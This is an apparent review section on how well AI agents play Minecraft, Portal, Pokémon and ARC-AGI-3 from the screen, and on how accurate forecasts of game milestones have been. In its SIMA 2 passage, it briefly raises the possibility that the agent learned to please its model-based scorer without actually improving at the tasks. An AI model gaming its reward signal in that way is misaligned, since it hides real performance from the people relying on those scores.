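By late 2026, successors had made more progress on the steps before the diamond than on finding one. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) tests an agent called Mirror under DreamerV3's time limit and ends each episode at the first death. After about 10 million steps, Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 8.6 per cent of 128 episodes. DreamerV3 made one in 1.7 per cent at the same stage, even though it had one-step crafting, faster block breaking and a reward for each item. Neither agent found a diamond. This is weak evidence that Mirror can't find diamonds, because an agent with Dreamer 4's success rate would have a 41 per cent chance of finding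 none in 128 episodes.

Other work tests new world models on simpler games. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) drops the image reconstruction that DreamerV3 relied on and evaluates the result on Crafter, a lightweight two-dimensional imitation of Minecraft, with a million steps of play. Crafter's scoring gives more credit for a new achievement reached in 1 per cent of episodes than for raising an old one from 90 to 100 per cent. An agent can therefore score higher by reaching more achievements occasionally, without gaining the reliability that the diamond agents lack.

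## How far do vision-language models get when they play from the screen?

A vision-language model, trained on images and text, can describe a screenshot of Minecraft, recall the rules of the game and suggest what to do next. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the furthest documented run towards the dragon by such a model. It reached the Nether, but it received text data about the game along with the screenshots. When models receive only screenshots, researchers have mostly tested them on short tasks, such as mining one kind of block or killing one monster.

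### Prompting a model or training it to press keys

A vision-language model can play without further training if a harness prompts it and turns its written answers into key presses. It can also be trained further on recorded play until it produces the key presses itself. Prompting needs no gameplay data and works with the newest and largest models, but these take seconds to answer. Training usually starts from a smaller model, which answers faster but reasons less well.

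In 2025, vision-language models that had not been trained to play games were very bad at controlling them. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind tested two versions of Gemini on short tasks in ten 3D games and research environments in *SIMA 2* (2025). Even after considerable work on the prompts, the small Flash-Lite version succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time and the larger Pro version 7 per cent.

Slow answers explain only part of the models' failures. *APPRENTICE* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses nine browser games that pause every 50 milliseconds until the model chooses an action, so slow models are not at a disadvantage. Qwen3.5-397B, a large general model, still succeeded in only 16 per cent of attempts. It won about 80 per cent of the time in a tile-matching puzzle, but never in three obstacle-avoidance games that require jumping or turning at the right moment.

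The same researchers then trained a model about a hundredth of that size, and it succeeded 57.8 per cent of the time. It learned from simple programs, one per game, that used the game's internal state to pick the right move. During the test the model had only the screenshots and the state of its own keys and mouse. But it had been trained on the same games, so the result doesn't show that a small trained model would do better in a new one.

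### SIMA 2 in games it had not practised

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite trained to play many games. It receives an instruction and video frames at a resolution of 720p, with no data from inside the game, and writes out commands for a keyboard and mouse. Its training has three stages:

1. It copies recorded human play from ten environments. In some recordings, one person gave instructions while another carried them out, so that each instruction really was the reason for the actions after it.
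2. It learns from a smaller set of recordings to which a larger Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue. People's key presses don't come with their thoughts, and these examples connect the two.
3. It practises tasks in the same environments by reinforcement learning, with automatic checks of whether it has succeeded.

The researchers kept two games out of this training, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. In Minecraft, they used 50 combat, mining and crafting tasks from MineDojo, with 15 random starts each. SIMA 2 managed 26 of the 50 kinds of task, while its predecessor managed two. For comparison, the researchers recruited people who had played video games but never these two. On their first attempts, these players succeeded at about 19 per cent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of a sample from ASKA.

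*SIMA 2* concludes that the agent approaches the level of a person playing the game for the first time. That is a low bar, because people learn so fast that the researchers stopped counting them as beginners after two or three tasks. The Minecraft comparison also favours the agent, since Gemini's original training included a great deal of material about Minecraft and the players had only a page of instructions. ASKA is the fairer test, because the game came out only in 2024.

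SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game without recordings of human play. In ASKA, one Gemini model proposed tasks and another scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, its scores rose above 50, the threshold for success, and came close to those of human players. This matters for sparse-reward games because nobody has to write a reward function or read the game's data. But because the scores come from a model, the agent could partly be learning to get higher scores from that model without getting better at the tasks.

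### How GROW gives credit to single actions

*GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent only for Minecraft. The agent meets the strict definition of a pixel-based agent because it receives only an instruction and the screen image, at 640 by 360 pixels, and uses native controls. It starts from Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and first learns to copy about three million examples from the human recordings that Baker and colleagues released. It then practises eight tasks by reinforcement learning: two of mining, four of crafting or smelting, and two of fighting. Each attempt scores 1 point if the game registers success and 0 otherwise.

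The learning algorithm is a variant of *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a standard method for training language models. GRPO makes several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than the group's average, so it needs no critic network to estimate returns. It normally treats a whole attempt as one training example. In Minecraft an attempt includes hundreds of images, too many for the model to take in at once, so GROW cuts each attempt into single steps. The action at step t of attempt i receives the credit

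rᵢ,ₜ = γ^(Hᵢ − t) × Rᵢ

where H is the number of steps in the attempt, R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and γ is 0.995. The algorithm then compares this credit with the average μ and standard deviation σ over all steps of all attempts in the group:

Aᵢ,ₜ = (rᵢ,ₜ − μ) / σ

A positive A makes the action more likely in future and a negative A makes it less likely.

Suppose every attempt lasts 128 steps, the agent's average on mining tasks. If half the attempts succeed, μ is 0.37. The last action of a successful attempt is then 0.63 above μ and the first is 0.16 above it, while every action of a failed attempt is 0.37 below. If 90 per cent of attempts succeed, μ rises to 0.67, and the first actions of even a successful attempt fall below it. Scoring early actions lower pushes the agent towards shorter routes, but it can discourage necessary preparation.

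The discount factor, γ, therefore matters a great deal. When Wu and colleagues lowered it to 0.9, success on crafting and smelting tasks fell from 68.4 to 34.9 per cent. Under the formula, in a task of 248 steps where half the attempts succeed, a γ of 0.9 leaves only about the last 37 steps of a successful attempt above the average, which may explain the drop. A diamond run is much longer, and even with γ at 0.995, an action 1,000 steps before the diamond would get less than 1 per cent of the credit.

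On more than 800 short tasks from the MCU collection, GROW beat all the earlier agents in the comparison:

| Kind of task | Best earlier agent | GROW, all tasks | Unpractised tasks, before reinforcement learning | Unpractised tasks, after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and mining blocks | 50.4% | 59.6% | 41.9% | 59.2% |
| Crafting and smelting | 39.1% | 68.4% | 21.3% | 68.2% |
| Combat | 39.2% | 49.0% | 19.8% | 47.5% |

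The last two columns show that practice on eight tasks improved the agent on hundreds of others, so it must have learned something general, such as how to handle menus or keep track of a target. However, these other tasks were new only to the reinforcement learning stage. The agent had already learned to do many of them by copying human recordings, which cover much of ordinary Minecraft. With the same amount of practice, PPO, a standard algorithm, did nearly as well at mining (58.2 per cent) and combat (45.4 per cent) but reached 43.9 per cent at crafting and smelting, so the new way of assigning credit helped mainly with crafting and smelting.

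Success rates also vary widely between tasks, with standard deviations of 29 to 37 percentage points. GROW has no memory beyond its recent observations, and Wu and colleagues describe it as mainly performing single, self-contained tasks, so these success rates are for separate steps toward a diamond. Nobody has yet reported how far GROW gets when it has to complete all the steps in one life.

### What memory adds on the way to the dragon

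Su and colleagues worked on the problem that GROW leaves open. They prompted three general models, without training them, and gave them a memory called *multimodal filesystem memory* (MFM). The harness saves each screenshot in a folder with the action the model took and the result. It also keeps a text index of what happened, where and when, which the model can search before opening old screenshots. The model adds its own files, with facts about the world, its current plan and short programs for actions it may need to repeat.

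The old screenshots let the model correct its mistakes. In one run it noted a pale animal on a hillside and planned to hunt it for food. It then enlarged the stored image, identified the animal as a wolf and looked for food elsewhere. With only written notes, the model would not have caught the mistake.

The researchers compared MFM with three alternatives in the same harness. One had no persistent memory. Another, PRO-LONG, keeps a searchable text log. The third, VISTA, keeps old screenshots, which the model can reopen by number but not search by content. The diamond task had ten milestones and a limit of 12,000 steps, or ten minutes of game time. The dragon task had 24 milestones and a limit of 36,000 steps, or half an hour. Each figure below averages three runs with different random seeds.

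| Memory | Model | Diamond task, of 10 | Dragon task, of 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| None | Claude Opus 5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| None | GPT-6 Astra | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| PRO-LONG | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| PRO-LONG | Claude Opus 5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| PRO-LONG | GPT-6 Astra | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| VISTA | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| VISTA | Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| VISTA | GPT-6 Astra | 9.7 | 12.7 |
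| MFM | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| MFM | Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| MFM | GPT-6 Astra | 10.0 | 16.0 |

Without persistent memory, GPT-6 Astra typically stalled around iron ore or the furnace. With MFM, it got a diamond in all three runs and reached 16 dragon milestones in all three. Memory mattered more than the choice of model: GPT-5.6 Sol with MFM beat GPT-6 Astra without memory by a wide margin on both tasks. Persistent memory doesn't explain the whole gap, because the version without it also lacked the harness's summary of recent events and its map of places visited.

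Three diamonds in three runs is a much better record than the VPT agent's success rate of almost 20 per cent. But three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 40 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra had a great deal of help. With every screenshot, the harness also gave it a block of text containing:

- its exact coordinates and the direction of its view
- its health, food and complete inventory
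- nearby creatures
- the milestones it had completed, as verified by the game, and those still to come
- recent events and the places it had already walked through.

The model could press individual keys, but it could also call commands such as "go to these coordinates" or "look in this direction", which read the game's data at every step while they ran. The harness had no ready-made routines for cutting down trees, digging mines or building portals. This is still not a pixel-based agent by the definition used earlier.

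Death also set the agent back less than in ObtainDiamond. An agent that died lost its inventory and everything it had built, but returned to the same world with its memory files intact. In one run, the agent recognised a grassy bank from an earlier life, dug in there and found iron. An agent that gets a new world after each death could not use such a memory.

### Which parts of the memory mattered

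Su and colleagues tested the agent's parts by removing them one at a time. On the dragon task, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 16 to 9.7 without the stored screenshots, to 9.3 when a plain chronological log replaced the index, and to 9.0 when the model could no longer turn its experience into updated notes and plans. Scores on the diamond task fell less, to between 8.7 and 9.3. GPT-5.6 Sol lost one diamond milestone and 1.7 dragon milestones when it could not write its own programs.

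These results suggest that every part helps, but the size of each effect is doubtful. With GPT-6 Astra, every version with one part removed scored well below VISTA's 12.7 on the dragon task. This is odd, because VISTA is a simpler system with neither a searchable index nor stored programs. Perhaps the parts depend on one another, or chance played a large role. The researchers also count 24 runs in these experiments, but three seeds for each combination of model, task and missing part would need 48.

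In a separate experiment, agents with programs from an earlier life needed 30 per cent fewer steps than agents without them to make an iron shield, 26 per cent fewer to cook meat and 7 per cent fewer to climb out of a deep hole. The agents without programs still solved all of these tasks.

Memory can also save money, because an agent that remembers a reliable routine can call the model less often. In one dragon run each with Claude Opus 5, the version with MFM cost $108 and the version without memory cost $969.

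### How far 16 of 24 milestones is from the dragon

The milestones are very unevenly spaced. The first 16 run from a log to a diamond pickaxe and sword, obsidian, a lighter for the portal, and netherrack, the ordinary rock of the Nether. The remaining eight require killing a blaze and an Enderman, making an Eye of Ender, reaching the End and defeating the dragon. An agent that has just entered the Nether is about 6 per cent of the way through, measured by the time the Gemini team, playing through code, took to kill the dragon.

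Su and colleagues also limited each run to half an hour. Expert speedrunners can finish the game in that time, but hardly anyone else can, and the Gemini team needed more than fifty times as long with four players. The runs are therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-6 Astra could kill the dragon in a day of game time. The memory systems with lower scores, however, stopped making progress before their steps ran out, which suggests that extra time alone would not have got them much further.

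Su and colleagues also mention an attempt posted online in which GPT-6 Astra failed to complete the dragon task even at maximum reasoning effort, whereas their own runs used high effort. They don't report how many milestones the attempt reached or what interface it used, so a forecaster can conclude only that more reasoning was not enough that time.

### Portal, Game Boy games and ARC-AGI-3

Prompted models have had more success in games that pause while they plan. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes CozyBlaze's Portal run, in which the game paused while GPT-6 Astra planned its moves. The model received the player's position as well as screenshots. It finished the game after 3,336 tool calls, which cost $571 at list prices. Portal requires a player to navigate in three dimensions and aim at particular walls, so the run is an advance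 in play from screenshots. It is weaker evidence of how models would do in Minecraft, because Portal has a fixed series of levels and people have published solutions to all of them since its release in 2007. CozyBlaze also warns against treating the run as a benchmark.

Game Boy games such as Pokémon are easier because they are two-dimensional and mostly turn-based. *SIMA 2* lists completing whole Game Boy and MS-DOS games among the long goals that researchers have set for general models. It contrasts its own screen-only interface with David Hershey's 2025 project, in which Anthropic's Claude played Pokémon but also received data on the game's underlying state. VideoGameBench, also from 2025, comes closer to play from pixels. According to Zhou and colleagues, it is one of the few benchmarks that allow both visual input and native keyboard and mouse controls, while most restrict models to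 text descriptions and special commands.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn a game it has never encountered, which none of these other games can test. Its small, abstract, turn-based games come without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

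The information the model retained affected its score more than its reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 per cent in the standard harness and 96.7 per cent in the other harness. This agrees with the Minecraft results, where a better memory raised the same model from 6.3 milestones to 16.

The model also learned quickly. In the better harness at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage here. The result makes it less likely that difficulty understanding the rules holds agents back in Minecraft, a game the models already know well.

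However, ARC-AGI-3 is poor evidence about visual perception. ARC Prize does not specify whether the model received pictures or a grid of numbers, but the model's notes refer to objects by exact coordinates and to colours by number ("color-8"), which suggests a grid. The games are also deterministic and wait for each move. An agent can master them without having to find a dark cave entrance on a noisy screen or hit a flying target.

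### What still holds these agents back

Speed is the easiest limit to measure. The 24-hour Portal run contains about 2 hours of play once the pauses are cut, so each tool call took about 24 seconds of waiting for 2 seconds of play. Su and colleagues' dragon runs took up to 14 hours for half an hour of game time, or up to 28 times real time. At that pace, a prompted model can play Minecraft only if the game is paused while the model responds.

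Researchers have two ways around this. One is to have a large model direct a small one. In one version of SIMA 2, the larger Gemini Pro periodically processed recent video and sent instructions to the faster agent that pressed the keys. The other is to have the model write programs that keep playing between its decisions, as the Gemini team did through the code interface. In one diamond run with MFM, GPT-6 Astra made only 130 calls for 12,000 steps, so each call covered an average of nearly five seconds of play.

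Aim is a separate difficulty, because a model may identify the right target and still miss it. Wu and colleagues tested this by having agents break obsidian with an iron pickaxe, which takes a long time and fails if the crosshair drifts off the block. GROW succeeded in 63.3 per cent of attempts. The same agent before reinforcement learning failed every attempt, as did JARVIS-VLA, an earlier vision-language agent. Su and colleagues' results are much weaker evidence about aim, since their harness could turn the player's view to an exact angle on command.

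Su and colleagues also tested how much agents depend on spatial memory. One agent explored a world, and new agents then had to find iron, gold or diamond ore there. Those that inherited the explorer's full memory succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts, compared with 1 of 12 for those that inherited none. Agents that inherited only the memory from before the explorer found the ore did no better than those with none, so the benefit came from knowing where the ore was rather than from better searching.

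The same figures show how badly these agents explore. An agent in an unknown world failed to find the ore within its step limit eleven times out of twelve. *SIMA 2* reports a similar weakness in unfamiliar games, where the agent failed mostly because it explored poorly, while human players failed mostly because they ran out of time. Training does help with short searches. When Wu and colleagues placed a witch outside the agent's view, GROW found and killed it in half of its attempts, while the untrained version and JARVIS-VLA never did. That search takes only seconds, though, while looking for a Nether fortress can take an hour.

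Combat combines most of these problems, since the target moves and hits back. It is GROW's weakest category, at 49 per cent. SIMA 2 also remained well short of experienced players in combat. Its paper gives the example of hunting a deer, which the player has to stalk from downwind and chase if the first blow misses. None of Su and colleagues' main runs passed the milestone of killing a blaze.

Their agents did produce a promising program for that fight. It searches each screenshot for patches of yellow, because a blaze has yellow rods while ordinary fire is orange. It then estimates the distance from the height of the patch, turns towards it and swings the sword without waiting for the model. Su and colleagues report that no agent got past the 16th milestone without a program of this kind. But none of the main runs scored above 16, so it is unclear how reliably the program wins.

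## How good have forecasts of game milestones been?

Forecasts of game milestones have been both too early and too late, sometimes by years. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers expected agents to outplay professional testers at all Atari games by about 2026, but one agent arguably did so in 2020. In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the top score in Montezuma's Revenge to rise steeply over the next two years, but it did not rise. Several of these errors had less to do with agents' abilities than with whether anyone was trying to reach the milestone, or with the exact wording of the question.

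### How to score a crowd's forecast

Metaculus collects forecasts from volunteers. When the answer is a number or a date, each volunteer submits a probability distribution, and the site combines these into a community forecast with a median and two quartiles. The answer is forecast to be equally likely to fall above or below the median, with a 50 per cent chance of falling between the quartiles. Once the answer is known, the site awards or deducts points. Alexander explains in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the site also calculates a forecast that gives more weight to people who have been right before.

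Manifold is a market that uses play money called mana. A YES share pays one mana if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the event has a 60 per cent chance expects to gain by buying at any price below 0.60 mana. Such trades push the price towards the traders' shared estimate of the probability.

On both sites, written *resolution criteria* decide what counts, and they can depart from common sense. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a market whose wording would let someone argue that Iran's Supreme Leader was out of power because he got stuck in a lift and missed a key meeting.

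Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) makes a good worked example. It asked for the best score on 14 January 2022 by any machine-learning model without domain knowledge. Forty-two people forecast it in early 2021, and the answer turned out to be 43,791. A simple way to score a probability p is the *Brier score*,

B = (p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

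| Part of the forecast | What the crowd expected | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 80,950 | 85% too high |
| Interval between the quartiles | 46,770 to 379,500 | Missed by 2,979 points |
| Chance of a score above 46,770 | 75% | Brier score 0.56 |
| Chance of a score above 1.5 million | 12.8% | Brier score 0.02 |

The same forecast looks good or bad depending on which part one scores. Missing the 50% interval is also only weak evidence of poor calibration, since a well-calibrated forecaster misses half of them.

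Metaculus gave the crowd a high score of 168, on a scale where spreading the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. The crowd had put a quarter of its probability on game scores below 46,770, whereas an even spread from 43,791 to 1.5 million would have put only 0.2 per cent there. Many forecasters evidently thought that the record might not change, but the crowd put most of its probability on a new one.

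### The Montezuma's Revenge record that stood still

The outcome of 43,791 is the score that Ecoffet and colleagues' Go-Explore reached without domain knowledge in 2020. The record therefore already existed when the question opened, and nobody beat it in time.

Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) asked the same thing for 14 February 2023. With 13 more months for progress, the median rose from about 81,000 to 1.084 million, and the crowd gave a 38.9 per cent chance of a score above 1.5 million. The answer was again 43,791, so this median was about 25 times too high. The two questions provide little more than one piece of evidence, because both depended on whether the same record would be broken.

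The criteria excluded the best system, Go-Explore with domain knowledge, which had scored 1,731,645, above the top of the range Metaculus offered. The exclusion explains why the answer was low, but it hardly explains why the forecasts were high, because it was in the title of both questions. At most, forecasters may have expected systems without domain knowledge to catch up soon.

Forecasters had some reason to expect further large gains. The best score without domain knowledge had grown more than fivefold between 2018 and the first version of Go-Explore in 2019, but the later version improved on that score by only 28 points. A forecaster who compared the two versions could have noticed that progress had stalled on the score used in the forecasting questions.

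It is harder to tell whether progress stalled because the problem was hard or because researchers lost interest. An agent had beaten the human record by 2021, so researchers had less reason to pursue a higher score under stricter rules, and Minecraft was becoming the main test. Those who kept using Montezuma's Revenge often measured how soon an agent starts to score, as Hou and colleagues did, and an agent can improve on that without coming near the record. Mhammedi and Cohan published a fairly simple search method in 2026, which suggests that researchers could have reached the record earlier if they had tried. This evidence is circumstantial, though, because researchers seldom publish failed attempts, so a lack of published results could mean either that many teams failed or that none tried.

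### Dates that keep moving away

An older forecast about the game erred in the opposite direction. Anthony's *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017) drew 90 forecasters on Metaculus and closed in August 2018 with an estimate of June 2019. If competency meant beating an average human's score, Burda and colleagues' RND agent achieved it in 2018, months before the estimated date.

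The next question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), was much more demanding, giving the agent less than 30 minutes. In March 2025 the median forecast was 18 October 2025, with a 50% chance of a date between November 2024 and December 2026. Metaculus later put the median at 29 April 2026. Both median dates have passed.

Thirty minutes is very little time for an agent with no prior knowledge. At 60 frames a second and four frames per decision, it allows 27,000 decisions, while random play finds the first key about once in half a million decisions. To succeed, an agent would need knowledge from elsewhere, such as other games or written guides to this one. The question is therefore mainly about general models and has little to do with exploration bonuses.

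A date that moves later is not necessarily a sign of bad forecasting. Suppose that an event has a constant chance λ per year of happening, in the sense that the probability of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). Then

median date = today + (ln 2) / λ

Each day that the milestone is not reached, the median forecast date moves one day later, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about λ. A shift in the median shows that forecasters have become more pessimistic only if it exceeds one day per day.

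### How one Atari game held up "weakly general AI"

The most popular question involving Montezuma's Revenge isn't really about games. Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) asks when a single system will meet four criteria:

1. It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell it from a person.
2. It scores at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
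3. It does as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam. It has only images of the pages to work from, and fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. It learns Montezuma's Revenge from visual input and standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The system must also be unified enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during the game, so four separate programs under one name don't qualify. Developers can settle the question with a demonstration or a credible statement. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

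A hundred hours is about 22 million frames, while RND used nearly 2 billion. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues' agent explored 15 rooms within 50 million frames, or about 230 hours. The criterion was therefore strict but not unreasonable for agents that learn the game from scratch.

In the blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, whybyfire argues that AI systems had long since met the other three criteria, leaving only the game. The blogger tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, on a simplified platform game with a similar layout of levels and ladders. Operator worked out most of the rules but got stuck on a ladder because it could not see that it was slowly climbing. It finished only after the blogger told it to keep pressing "up". A trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* named the same obstacle when betting 500 mana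 on NO. That market stood at 29 per cent in March 2025.

The crowd's forecast date quickly moved later. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the same question under a newer title, had a median of 2026 in February 2025. The Metaculus date was 16 April 2027 by September, and a month later the date on Anthony's question was 17 October 2027. In spring 2026 the Metaculus estimate was 11 April 2028. It had moved a year later in the roughly seven months since September, so the expected wait had grown. AI systems improved a great deal over the same months, so forecasters were probably reacting to the lack of progress on this one criterion, or to nobody working on it.

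In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached level 3 of Montezuma's Revenge in a run that paused the game while the model chose its moves. The pauses might not disqualify it, because the criterion limits the equivalent hours of play, not the time spent thinking. But the run may not have explored all 24 rooms, since a player can finish the first level without entering every one. The same system would also have to meet the other criteria. The April 2028 estimate predates the run, so it doesn't show whether forecasters think the run counts.

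### What Manifold traders expected of Minecraft

Traders in two Manifold markets bet on when an AI agent would defeat the Ender Dragon. Manifold lists both markets' prices in September 2025, in *Will any agent perform better on Minecraft (or comparable open world game)*, and again in November. Traders in three other markets bet on something far harder, a win in under ten minutes under the rules speedrunners call RSG, which require a random world and forbid exploiting glitches.

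| Event | Price | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dragon killed before 2026 | 11% (September 2025), 9% (November and December 2025) | No known kill by an AI agent before September 2026 |
| Dragon killed before 2027 | 40% (September 2025), 46% (November 2025) | Killed from September 2026, through tools and code |
| Under ten minutes, before 2026 | 5% (late 2025) | No known run |
| Under ten minutes, before 2027 | 12% (March 2026) | No known run |
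| Under ten minutes, before 2028 | 30% (September 2025), 60% (October 2025), 44% (March 2026) | Still a year to go |

If a win through a code interface counts, the market prices on killing the dragon were respectable. The 9 per cent forecast has a Brier score of 0.008, and the 46 per cent forecast has 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a coin flip. If only play from pixels counts, no agent has killed the dragon yet, and the 46 per cent forecast is on course to score 0.21. How well traders did in the second market therefore depends on an interface condition that the market's title doesn't mention.

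The ten-minute markets have more detailed rules, but traders still disagree about what they mean. Manifold's *AI beats Minecraft (RSG) in under 10 minutes before 2028?* forbids slowing the game, human help and using scripts to work out the world's seed. It allows Ninjabrain, a calculator speedrunners use to locate strongholds, and software that gives the agent data on the blocks and creatures in view. It also allows hard-coded bots, which surprised one trader who had assumed "AI" meant a system that learns. Another trader described a hard-coded bot that had already finished Minecraft in about three hours. That bot succeeded after many attempts, and it could see every block within range, even hidden ones, which the market forbids.

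A trader in Manifold's *AI beats Minecraft (RSG) in under 10 minutes before 2027?* points out that the official speedrunning rules ban such outside software. If those rules were applied strictly, the agent would have only what a person sees and a keyboard and mouse, and the trader thought its chance would then be "basically 0%". The price therefore reflects both a forecast about AI and a guess about how the market's creator will rule. The earliest of the three markets, *AI beats Minecraft (RSG) in under 10 minutes before 2026?*, relies on the others for how to resolve it.

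The swings in the before-2028 market are another reason for caution. The price doubled from 30 per cent in Manifold's September 2025 listing to 60 per cent in its October listing, without a matching change in the task's difficulty. Only 146 people had traded in the market by March 2026, and a few confident traders can move the price a long way in a market that small. The goal is also extreme, since the Gemini team would have had to play more than 160 times faster to meet it.

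One trader in the before-2028 market wrote, "i think it's a matter of will there be an attempt". For a forecast, the point can be put as a product:

P(milestone by date T) = P(feasible by T) × P(someone succeeds in time, given that it is feasible) × P(the result counts, given success)

If there were an 80 per cent chance that a ten-minute win would be feasible by the end of 2027, a 60 per cent chance that someone would then put in the work and succeed, and a 90 per cent chance that the win would satisfy the rules, the overall probability would be 43 per cent, close to the market's price in March 2026. Someone much more pessimistic about the technology but certain that a laboratory would try could reach the same figure, so a forecaster can't infer from the price alone which view the traders hold.

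### Portal 2, Pokémon and games an agent has never played

Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) requires a win on the agent's first run. The median forecast from its 18 forecasters was 30 July 2029, with quartiles in March 2027 and April 2033. GPT-6 Astra won the original Portal in 2026, according to a summary on the news site OODA Loop. That doesn't settle a question about Portal 2, but it is a reason to take the early part of the forecast interval seriously. However, a strict reading of "first run" might not allow a game that pauses while the model thinks.

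Forecasts about other games became more pessimistic while the models improved. Metaculus' *What will be the highest average score among a selected subset* (2025) concerns the best result on VideoGameBench, a set of older games played from the screen, on 1 January 2028. The median forecast fell from 64.2 per cent in August 2025, with 30 forecasters, to 42.6 per cent by June 2026, with 57. Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer* is a market on games the agent has had no chance to practise, and its probability fell from 65 per cent in January 2025 to 47 per cent by April 2026. The agent must match an amateur who is also new to the game in more than half of a wide variety of games, including shooters and flight simulators. The programmers may spend a few days connecting the agent to each game.

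Early forecasters may have been too hopeful, and later ones may have seen how poorly general models played when they had to react quickly, so neither fall shows that agents got worse at games. Attention affects this forecast as well, because a benchmark score rises only when someone runs the benchmark with a good model.

Forecasts over a few months have done better so far. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores its author's predictions from January 2026. The author gave about an 80 per cent chance that, within the year, an AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, using only a generic harness. In May, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, the company's Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play. The author judged that the prediction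 had come true, which gives it a Brier score of 0.04.

The harder prediction, given about a 20 per cent chance, was that an AI would win at the card game Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player with 50 hours of practice. It had not come true by mid-August. One project's agents, using a harness made for the game, won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of the 21 runs played two levels higher. The author concluded that game play was "a bit ahead" of the January forecasts as a whole.

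### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked when tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them in less than a year if it chose to. It told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. The forecasts therefore reflect more directly what researchers expect from the technology, but they are harder to check because a task can be feasible for years before anyone performs it.

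One of the tasks was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. The median answers gave this a 10 per cent chance by 2021 and 50 per cent by 2026. In early 2020 DeepMind announced that its Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard benchmark, including Montezuma's Revenge. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible, six years before the median date.

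That judgement took some interpretation. Atari consoles had hundreds of games besides those 57, but Grace found that the benchmark's designers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a longer list, so an agent that can play all 57 can probably learn the rest. The human testers had practised each game for only about two hours, and people have posted higher scores online. When Alexander graded the survey in 2023, he described the task as beating the best human players and marked it as not yet achieved. The forecast was therefore either six years too late or still undecided, depending on which humans the agent had to beat.

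Only 19 or 20 of the survey's 352 respondents answered each version of this question, because each respondent saw a random selection of questions. The forecasts also differed between versions. Respondents asked when the milestone would reach a given probability put a 90 per cent chance at 15 years, while those asked how likely it was by a fixed year gave only 60 per cent at 20 years.

The researchers repeated the survey in 2022, and Alexander compared the answers:

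| Game milestone | Median date in 2016 | Median date in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of training | 2021 | 2027 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2024 or 2025 | 2032 |
| Beat the best Atari players without game-specific knowledge | 2026 | 2027 |
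| Play a random game as well as a novice after less than ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 |

Over the six years between the surveys, the median date for these six milestones moved about five and a half years later, compared with a typical shift of three years across all 32 milestones in the survey. Alexander suspects that many respondents have no detailed model and choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as "about five years", whatever the current year is. The 2022 respondents gave 2027 as the date for winning the World Series of Poker, although Alexander's graders judged that an AI had been good enough to win it since 2019.

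The forecast for Angry Birds is the clearest failure. Researchers surveyed in 2016 were 90 per cent sure that an AI would beat the best players by 2022, but none had done so when Alexander wrote in 2023. This may be because large laboratories had little to gain from the task, though it may also be harder than it looks.

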